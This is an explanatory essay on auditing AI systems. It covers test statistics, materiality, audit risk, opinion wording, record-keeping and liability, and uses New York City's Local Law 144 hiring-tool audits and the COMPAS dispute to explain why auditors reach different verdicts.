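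*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. This chance matters because a developer can often fix the failures it knows about. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can continue until it falls below a limit set in advance. On records of real coding agents, the bound was tighter than a simple alternative that also corrects for repeated checks. The method can allow for known differences between test tasks and real ones, and for imperfect AI judges if people check some of the labels.

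### Deciding which failures matter

Auditors call an error material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. Financial auditors usually start by setting a numerical threshold. *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)*, published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, describes common practice. The auditor picks a figure that matters to readers, such as profit before tax or total assets, and takes a percentage of it, usually from an expected range. If the auditor chooses 5% of a €2 million profit, errors that add up to more than €100,000 are material. The auditor can go outside the expected range but has to start from one that other auditors would recognise.

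AI auditors have no customary range for acceptable failure rates. A 1% failure rate might be trivial if the failures are clumsy sentences but intolerable if they are recipes for poison. The number of people affected matters too. If pupils at one school make 200 dangerous requests a year, a system that fails 1% of the time will give them about two usable answers. Across 10,000 such schools, it will give about 20,000.

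The IAASB's guidance gives auditors factors to consider rather than a numerical threshold. These include how many people the matter affects, whether the error was intentional, whether it breaks a law and how serious the consequences would be. Errors that are small individually can also be material together. One vague reply about household chemicals might not worry a head teacher, but thirty might contain enough detail for a pupil to piece together a method.

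Materiality doesn't depend on the level of assurance. An auditor does less work for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance, but a failure that would change a head teacher's decision is equally material in both cases. The auditor therefore can't use the lower price of a limited engagement to justify overlooking more serious failures.

In the chatbot audit, the auditor might treat a failure rate of 1% as unsafe and 0.1% as acceptable. The auditor might also decide that the system fails, whatever its rate, if it even once gives instructions for a weapon that could kill many people. Another auditor could defend different figures, since the criterion doesn't contain any.

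### How sure the auditor has to be

The 95% upper bound is based on how often an unsafe chatbot would produce a clean record, so it does not mean there is a 95% chance that this chatbot is safe. To work out that chance, the auditor also needs an estimate, made before the tests, of how likely the chatbot is to be safe.

Suppose the auditor initially thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, ignoring the rates in between. A chatbot with the higher rate would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, and one with the lower rate about 74% of the time. The probability that a chatbot that passes them all is unsafe is then 5/(5 + 74), or about 6%. If the auditor counts the 300 tests as 194 because the prompts were similar, the chances of passing become 14% and 82%, and the probability that the chatbot is unsafe rises to about 15%.

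Whether 15% is too high depends on how much would be lost by each mistake. Let F be the loss from wrongly failing the chatbot and P the loss from wrongly passing it. If q is the probability that it is unsafe, passing it has an expected loss of q × P, and failing it has an expected loss of (1 − q) × F. Failing it has the lower expected loss when q is greater than F/(F + P).

An auditor who thinks a wrong pass is nine times as bad as a wrong fail gets a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and fails the chatbot at 15%. An auditor who thinks it is three times as bad gets a threshold of 25% and passes it. The two auditors have the same evidence and agree about what it shows.

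The earlier choices can matter as much as the costs. If neither auditor had corrected for similar prompts, the probability would have been 6%, and both would have passed the chatbot. If they had counted the reply about household chemicals as a failure, the probability would have been about 40% even without the correction, and both would have failed it.

Kaur derives the same rule and uses it to set the number of tests in advance. If a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, it needs 915 tests without a failure to choose between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. To choose between 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs 92,097. The rarest harms can require more tests than anyone could practically run, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger test sets.

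An auditor who passes the chatbot despite a 15% chance that the pass is wrong has in effect treated a wrong pass as less than six times as bad as a wrong fail, even if the file contains no such figure. Writing the ratio down lets other people challenge it, though putting numbers on harm to a child and on a company's lost sales may seem falsely precise.

Auditors should probably weigh a wrong verdict by its consequences for the people who rely on the audit and the people the system affects, since materiality depends on what readers need. The auditor's own interests instead favor a pass, because a client that fails may hire someone else next year, while a wrong pass may never come to light.

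An auditor whose result is near the threshold can also run more tests if the plan allows it. About 80 more clean tests of the same design would bring the probability below 10%.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors decide how much to test with the audit risk model. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially wrong. It has three parts:

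- Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material error before anyone considers the company's controls.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will fail to prevent or catch such an error in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss an error that exists.

AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* multiplies inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get audit risk. If an auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, detection risk must be no more than 5% ÷ (80% × 50%), or 12.5%. The auditor can't directly influence inherent or control risk, so a riskier company requires more testing to lower detection risk.

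For the chatbot, inherent risk is the chance that the underlying model would give dangerous instructions at a material rate, and control risk is the chance that the company's filters and monitoring would not stop it. An accountant can estimate the risk of error in a shop's stock from previous audits and similar shops. But the chatbot may be three months old, with a new underlying model and no recorded failures because nobody has looked for them. An inherent risk estimate of 80% would then reflect how worried the auditor is, and a colleague could estimate 30% without contradicting any data.

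The cautious solution is to set both risks at 100%. The PCAOB already requires something like this for control risk, because an auditor who wants to rely on a company's controls, and so assume less than the maximum risk, must test them. Detection risk then has to be 5%, which takes about 300 clean tests if a 1% failure rate is material. With the accountant's figures of 80% and 50%, 207 would be enough, but both figures are guesses.

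Detection risk is easier to estimate because it depends on the auditor's own work. For independent tests, it is the chance that a chatbot with a material failure rate passes every test. Kaur calculates that if the failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 520 prompts would find no failures about 59% of the time, and a test of 2,100 prompts about 12%. The positive control described earlier gives a similar estimate for human testers.

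Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails can make an AI system look safer than it is, because safeguards can fail on the same request. A request written in an obscure dialect might get past the model's training and the company's filter, and might also be missing from the auditor's test set. When the three safeguards tend to fail together in this way, the true risk is higher than the multiplied estimate.

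In the accountant's example, 5% is the chance, before testing, that a material error exists and the auditor misses it. An auditor who compares costs should instead use the chance that an error exists once the tests come back clean. That chance is higher because the auditor has ruled out the cases in which the tests would have found an error. If error-free accounts always pass, it is 5/(5 + 60), or about 8%.

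The IAASB considers that the level of assurance can't ordinarily be quantified. In audits of AI systems, the model is probably most useful for making the auditor explain which safeguards the opinion relies on and what evidence there is for each.

### Wording the opinion

The auditor who passes the chatbot at 15% still can't claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, because the corrected upper bound is 1.5%. The auditor could report that version 4 of the chatbot, with its filters on, gave no usable instructions in response to 300 requests of the listed types in November 2026, and that this supports a failure rate below about 1.5% for such requests.

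Compact advises auditors to conclude only that a system met the criteria when they examined it, since even good tests can't guarantee how it will behave later. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. A conclusion about the chatbot might lapse if the company changes the underlying model or turns off a filter. The assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose would also show readers how much the auditor had relied on the company's own claims.

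When the evidence is limited, the auditor can draw a narrower conclusion. Suppose the company refuses to show the auditor how its filter works, and the tests cover only requests in English. The auditor could give an opinion on English requests alone, or a qualified opinion that the chatbot meets the criterion except for the possible effects of what the auditor couldn't examine. If the missing evidence could change the whole result, the auditor should disclaim an opinion, as auditors of large online platforms sometimes do, or withdraw if the law permits.

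Under the IAASB's rules, if a client's restrictions would force an auditor to disclaim a conclusion, the auditor must decline the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Otherwise a company could limit access, pay for a report with no opinion and still advertise that it had hired an auditor. The auditor also can't agree to change the terms partway through without a good reason, and even with one, can't disregard evidence obtained before the change.

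Compact acknowledges that nobody has yet defined "sufficient" evidence for systems whose behaviour varies and changes. An auditor who declines to give an opinion may therefore be more careful than one who signs an opinion, or may have a stricter idea of what is enough.

### Keeping a record that others can check

A verdict can be defensible and still turn out to be wrong. The IAASB's guidance is to evaluate an auditor's judgment by whether the auditor applied the relevant principles competently and whether the judgment fitted the facts the auditor knew up to the date of the report. If a pupil gets dangerous instructions from the chatbot a month after the report, this alone doesn't show that the auditor judged badly. The auditor will need records to show what the evidence was and why the choices were reasonable.

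The most useful records are those the auditor makes before seeing the results. Once the reply about household chemicals has arrived, it is easy to find reasons for not counting it. Kaur recommends registering the types of harm, the failure rates that the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule in advance. For the chatbot, the plan might look like this:

| Choice | Decision before testing | Rejected alternative and reason |
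|---|---|---|
| Sample | 25 templates with 12 variants each | Real pupils' requests, because the chatbot is not yet in use |
| Tester effort | Two chemists for three days, filters on | Two weeks of testing, because of the budget; the report will state this limit |
| Scoring | A reply fails if a toxicologist thinks a pupil could act on it | An AI judge alone, because it missed one known failure in five |
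| Materiality | A 1% failure rate, or any instructions for a weapon of mass harm | A rate alone, because it would treat all failures as equally serious |
| Threshold | Fail if the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 10% | 25%, because pupils would bear the cost of a wrong pass |

The third column lets a reviewer see whether the auditor considered a stricter test and why they rejected it. A limited budget is a weak reason, but a reader who knows about it can take it into account.

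Under ISAE 3000, the auditor's file must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand the work, the evidence and the significant judgments. If information conflicts with the final conclusion on a significant matter, the auditor must record how they dealt with it. After completing the file, the auditor may not delete anything until the retention period ends, and must record who made any later change and why. The IAASB warns auditors against using "professional judgment" to justify a decision that the facts don't support.

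A second practitioner can catch mistakes that the first is too committed to notice. ISAE 3000 requires a second practitioner's review only if the law or the firm's policy does. The reviewer discusses the significant matters with the lead auditor, reads the proposed report and the key records, and evaluates the main judgments and conclusions. The lead auditor can't date the report until the review is finished. The reviewer may also consider whether the team consulted properly about differences of opinion. If one of the chemists thinks the household chemicals reply was usable, the file should record that view and why the lead auditor overruled it.

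The reviewer normally works for the same firm, which wants to keep the client, so this review is weaker than a second audit. Still, the lead auditor has to persuade at least one colleague who can read the whole file. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting it influence the conclusions.

### What published evaluations leave out

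Readers who never see the file depend on what the report tells them. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form for this information, which evaluators could publish separately or include in an existing report. They based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with 10 experts. The card has six parts:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
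- what they evaluated and why, and when the results will be out of date
- how they did it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the company chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

In each part, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations.

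Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a little and 2 for thorough coverage. The average across all topics was 0.86. Reports scored highest on acknowledging limitations (1.30) and describing what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on integrity (0.15), which covers how the company chose and paid the evaluators. Only 7 of the 20 specified the evaluators' access or resources, 4 mentioned peer review or quality checks before publication, and none explained when its results would go out of date.

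Practice varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents scoring between 0.56 and 1.44. Rules were little help, since only 2 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the researchers examined called for disclosing evaluators' access and resources.

The interviews help explain the gaps. Experts said that people judge evaluators mainly by reputation and impressions of their earlier work. Companies give access to their models voluntarily, and commercial pressure to release quickly can shorten testing. One interviewee attributed missing details partly to a lack of time and partly to a belief that the technical results need no explanation. Policymakers often read the reports only for the main points, so the reports' main users are other evaluators.

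These scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were. A report could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Many of the 20 reports were developers' own accounts of their models, so it makes little sense to ask how the company selected an independent auditor. Readers also can't tell from a card whether its contents are true.

The reports are now old, but Kaur's more recent review of nine public documents on advanced models found similar gaps in the statistics. Only one result came with exact counts of both failures and tests, and no document gave the information about similar prompts that a reader would need to interpret such counts. Without both counts, a reader can't calculate even the simple bound for a clean record.

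### Liability when no standard defines due care

An auditor who signs a wrong opinion may be sued for negligence. The court would ask whether the auditor took the care that a reasonably competent professional would have taken. Financial auditors have rules that describe much of this care. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* cites the PCAOB's requirement of due professional care, which includes an appropriate level of scepticism throughout the audit. If an accountant never attended the stock count, a claimant can point to the specific rule the accountant broke.

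AI auditors have few such rules, and even fields with long experience of checking models have held back from writing them for the newest systems. In 2026, US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk but left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes. A court therefore could not simply use that guidance to measure reasonable care in auditing a chatbot.

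Courts have dealt with missing or inadequate professional rules. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry them, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt precautions and that courts decide what care requires. An AI auditor therefore can't defend skipping a check for clustered prompts by saying that nobody else does it, especially if the check takes little effort and is well known.

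English law gives more weight to professional opinion. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject such opinion if it has no logical basis. In a dispute over the chatbot, experts might disagree about whether 300 tests were enough or 3,000 were needed. The auditor's written reasons for choosing 300 would matter because the court would have no published minimum to consult.

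Auditors can also set a standard by which they are later judged. If they promise an audit under ISAE 3000 in the contract or the report, a claimant can compare the audit file with the standard's requirements. If the firm's manual requires a second review and nobody carried one out, the claimant will probably cite the missing review too.

A careless auditor may not be liable to many of the people who relied on the report. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence to a lender who was not their client. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who bought shares relying on its accounts. Many US states follow a somewhat broader rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law, which allows claims by a limited group whom the professional meant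 to inform. A head teacher might belong to that group if the auditor wrote the report for schools.

These cases were about financial losses, and courts may be more willing to protect people who suffer physical injury. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that had the magazine's seal of approval. She alleged that the magazine hadn't tested them properly. A "safe for teenagers" certificate on a chatbot's website is more like that seal than a set of accounts.

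Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, if they follow established best practice. Until the profession agrees on what best practice is, an auditor seeking this protection would have to prove much the same thing as one defending a negligence claim.

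## Why two auditors reach different verdicts

Two competent auditors can examine the same AI system, keep good records and still disagree. There are four main causes:

- **Scope:** they examine different things. One tests the software alone, and the other also looks at what staff do with its output.
- **Measurement:** they examine the same thing but measure it differently, for example by leaving different people out of the data.
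- **Weighting or threshold:** they have the same measurements but disagree about which ones matter most or where the pass mark should be.
- **Inconsistency:** an auditor who judged the same evidence twice might not reach the same verdict both times.

Each cause needs a different remedy. A regulator can settle disagreements about scope by defining what auditors must examine, but that does little about an auditor whose strictness varies from day to day. New York City's law on hiring tools is the best-studied example because several firms have published audits under the same rules.

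### What Local Law 144 fixes and leaves open

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, and fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

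The law's rules prescribe a metric called the impact ratio. The auditor first calculates a rate for each group. If the tool selects candidates, the rate is the share of the group that it selects. If the tool scores them, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

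Local Law 144 and its rules set no pass mark. Many employers and auditors borrow one from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 lets an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 publish the figure and keep using the tool, although doing so may break other laws.

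The rules also say little about how to carry out the audit. Before the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection finalised the rules, it published a comment from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, which pointed out that the law defined the ratio but not the procedures that would make an audit adequate.

### One group of applicants, two ratios

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The men's selection rate is 40% and the women's is 30%, so the impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths.

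A second auditor notices that 60 of the women the tool rejected had sent incomplete applications, and leaves them out. The women's rate becomes 150 out of 440, or 34.1%, and the ratio rises to 0.85.

| Applicants counted | Women's rate | Men's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Everyone except 60 rejected women with incomplete applications | 34.1% | 40% | 0.85 |
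| Everyone except those 60 women and 60 rejected men with incomplete applications | 34.1% | 45.5% | 0.75 |

The last row shows that the exclusion helps only because it affects women more than men. Either auditor could defend their choice. The tool can't properly assess an application with half the answers missing, which is a reason to leave it out. But if the form causes more women than men to give up, leaving those women out hides part of the problem.

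The exclusion changes the result under the usual test of significance as well as under the four-fifths rule. If the tool really selected men and women at equal rates, a gap at least as large as the first auditor's would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time. A gap at least as large as the second auditor's would arise about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% limit.

### Different scope

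Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law doesn't specify whether to audit the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or part of it. Suppose recruiters reread the applications the tool rejected and advance 30 of the women but none of the men. An auditor of the tool still gets 0.75, while an auditor of the whole process gets 36 ÷ 40, or 0.9.

The verdict can also depend on which groups the auditor compares. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups and the tool selects 50 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 36 Black women. The ratio for women compared with men is 0.84, as is the ratio for Black compared with white applicants, but the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.72. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November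 2024, carried out by 11 auditors. Every ratio below 0.8 came from an analysis by race or by race and sex together, so none of the audits would have shown one if the law had covered only sex.

Some effects are visible only across several employers. Fortune (2026) reported on a Stanford study of racial disparities in hiring algorithms from the vendor pymetrics. The researchers warned that when many employers share an algorithm, it can affect patterns of "systemic rejection", in which the same applicant might be turned down everywhere for the same reason. An audit of one employer would miss this. When BABL AI (2023) audited a pymetrics product for the New York law, it considered the narrower question of whether the company's bias testing met the audit criteria and whether its statements were free from material misstatement.

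Employers also decide whether an audit happens. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, meaning that its output is the only factor, outweighs any other factor, or overrides conclusions from other sources, including people. Two employers using the same model could reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit because one gives the score slightly more weight.

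Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 students searched in late 2023 for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

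These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool outside the law, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said the law didn't apply. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so employers of hourly workers may behave differently.

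### Different measurements

Auditors who agree on what to examine must still choose which data to use. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with the law between July 2023 and January 2024. One auditor said that the city's guidance hardly discussed how to sample data, so an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, but a reader who sees only the published ratios could not tell whether an auditor had.

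Auditors often don't control the data. Employers usually rent their tools from vendors, but the law places its duties on employers. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted sharing data and that non-disclosure agreements made it harder to get. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half the applicants were women, because about half the US population is. If an auditor applied the same assumption to the people selected, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 1 regardless of whom the tool selected.

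Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined had such gaps. The researchers calculated how much the missing answers could change the results. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and all x applicants who gave no answer also belong to that group, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). In the example above, suppose another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 150/600 to 250/600. With the men's rate still at 40%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.04.

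When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools were biased, but a reported ratio of 0.85 is weak evidence when the auditor doesn't know the race of most applicants.

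Two auditors can also get different ratios from the same data, because the rules let them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of it, since small numbers give erratic rates. Suppose a tool selects 40% of white applicants, 34% of Black applicants and 9 of the 15 applicants from a much smaller group. An auditor who includes the small group gets a ratio of 0.57 for Black applicants, because the small group's 60% rate is the highest. An auditor who leaves it out gets 0.85.

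The law defines this ratio in one sentence, but auditors interpreted it in at least two ways. If they always divided by the highest group's rate, no ratio would exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of these audits were by DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining results sometimes compared groups against one other than the most selected. In another case, the auditor seems to have chosen the highest group only from those above 2%, but also reported ratios for the smaller groups.

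Using the median as the cutoff creates a different problem for scoring tools. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But the employer interviews only the top 100, of whom 65 are men and 35 are women, so the ratio at that cutoff is 0.54. An auditor can follow the rules exactly and report the first figure, which is a poor guide to who gets an interview. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

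Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few real records. Only 16% of audit reports used it, but its quality varied widely. Some test data was just scores from a random number generator, which would show roughly equal rates for every group however biased the tool was. Employers may also rely on data that the vendor pooled from several customers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that published it.

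Better software could prevent some arithmetic errors, but auditors would still face the harder choices. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that the auditing firm Eticas built to automate the law's tests. They still had problems with data requirements, data reliability and the choice of metrics.

### Different weights and thresholds

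Two auditors who agree on every ratio can still reach different verdicts, because each must turn perhaps 23 numbers into one conclusion. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and 14 combinations of sex and group. One auditor might fail a tool if any ratio is below 0.8, while another might fail it only if the ratios for the largest groups are below 0.8.

The number of ratios in each audit helps to explain two findings that seem to conflict. Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 published ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. If every audit had 23 ratios, each with an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio. A rule that fails a tool for one low ratio can therefore fail far more tools than the 2.3% figure suggests. This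 can't account for the whole gap between the findings, because real ratios aren't independent and the two samples differ.

Auditors can also disagree about small samples. If a tool selects 20 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75, the same as in the earlier example with ten times as many people. Even if the tool treated men and women equally, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in ten. An auditor who uses the four-fifths rule alone would flag the tool, but one who also requires statistical significance would not. Auditors may also weigh the harm of wrongly passing a tool against the harm of wrongly failing one differently.

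The four-fifths rule has become an unofficial target. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed described it as flawed but said they had to address it to satisfy clients. An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives potential plaintiffs evidence, so it has a reason not to publish. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. If so, the published audits are an unusually favourable sample.

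Auditors disagree about whether they should give a verdict. Groves and colleagues found four kinds of service: preparing a client for an audit, carrying it out, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that somebody else had audited properly. Some people thought an auditor could give advice and remain independent. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and two avoided calling themselves auditors for that reason.

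A "pass" can mean something quite different from what a job applicant would expect. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* page (2026) reports that the vendor's Matching Model, which scores applicants, passed BABL AI's 2026 audit on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. These three areas match the criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, but those criteria set no minimum ratio for disparate impact, so a company could pass by correctly measuring a large disparity.

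Gerchick and colleagues criticise BABL AI for passing the same model in its 2023 and 2024 audits even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published BABL AI audit that reported a failure. That might mean the criteria are easy to meet, or that companies that fail don't publish their audits.

### When two valid measures conflict

Sometimes more careful work can't settle the disagreement, because each auditor has chosen a reasonable definition of fairness and no system can satisfy both. The standard example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Verma and colleagues cite this as an audit that revealed systemic racial bias. Northpointe,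 the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants with high scores did reoffend.

Both descriptions can be true. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 people in group B will. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

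| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 120 |
| Total people the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| People who won't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of those wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

An auditor who asks whether a flag means the same for both groups will pass the tool, while one who asks whether innocent people in both groups run the same risk of a flag will fail it. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that if the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, flags that are equally reliable for both groups must come with unequal error rates. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more for the decision at hand, and the criteria should state that choice.

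### The same companies, checked twice

An auditor's own inconsistency is the hardest cause to detect, because auditors rarely judge the same evidence twice. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". Trained people can therefore change their verdicts even when the evidence and the question stay the same, though the rate may be different for AI auditors.

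The closest thing to a repeated check under Local Law 144 is the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's own enforcement, published in December 2025. The Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

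These are large differences for two public bodies applying the same law to the same companies, but they could have several causes. The Comptroller's staff may have searched more thoroughly, read the law more strictly or made fewer mistakes. They also knew they were checking someone else's work, which gave them a reason to look for problems. And "potential" non-compliance may have an innocent explanation, such as a tool that the law doesn't cover. The Comptroller blamed the department at least partly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance checks and poor handling of complaints.

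The department agreed to most of the recommendations and has since changed its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list any automated employment tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. More enforcement will probably lead to more audits, but none of these changes sets a threshold for passing one.

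### How to measure agreement

Counting how often two auditors agree can be a badly misleading way to compare them when most systems pass. Suppose two auditors assess the same 100 systems. Each passes 90, and they give the same verdict on 84.

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A passes** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **Auditor A fails** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

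The two auditors agreed on 84% of the systems, but auditor B passed eight of the ten that auditor A failed. If a regulator relied on them to find unsafe systems, its choice of auditor would matter a great deal.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If both auditors handed out their passes at random, they would both pass a system 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. They would therefore agree on 82% of systems without looking at any of them. Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

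κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.11 is very poor. If each auditor had passed 50 systems instead of 90, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

That sensitivity to the pass rate is also a weakness, because it makes kappas from different groups of systems hard to compare. Reporting agreement on passes and failures separately helps. Here, when one auditor passes a system, the other does too 91% of the time, but when one fails a system, the other does so only 20% of the time. When the possible opinions are ordered, like the three that auditors can give on online platforms, a weighted version of kappa treats a one-step disagreement as less serious than a two-step one.

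Measuring how well auditors agree requires a large sample. Even with 100 systems, a rough 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.11 runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, which is too wide to show whether the auditors agree moderately well or no better than chance. Few regulators could afford to have 100 AI systems audited twice.

An experiment could show why auditors disagree, which kappa doesn't. Researchers could let several auditors assess the same systems however they liked, then fix the scope in a second round, the data and formula in a third, and the pass mark in a fourth. If agreement rose sharply in the third round, measurement would be the main problem. Any disagreement left after the fourth would come from auditors' own inconsistency or from parts of the judgment that the rules still didn't cover. To check for inconsistency, the researchers could also give each auditor a few of the same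 files again under different names.

### What comparisons exist

No published study appears to have had several professional auditors independently assess the same AI system and then compared their verdicts. The closest comparisons are between audits that weren't designed to be compared. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers an audit of Eightfold's testing of its Matching Model as of March 2025. BLDS's *Bias Audit of Morgan Stanley’s Use of Eightfold Model for Scoring Applicants* (July 2025) covers the use of an Eightfold model on one bank's applicants. Even if the two reports gave different ratios, this wouldn't show that the auditors disagreed, because they audited different things.

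Comparing audits before and after a change of auditor doesn't help much either. Gerchick and colleagues matched 13 audit reports from 2023 with reports from 2024, and almost all had the same auditor in both years. One exception was Covey, a recruitment tool vendor, which switched from Conductor AI to Idiro Analytics. But the audits were a year apart, and the reports generally lacked version numbers that would show whether a tool had changed.

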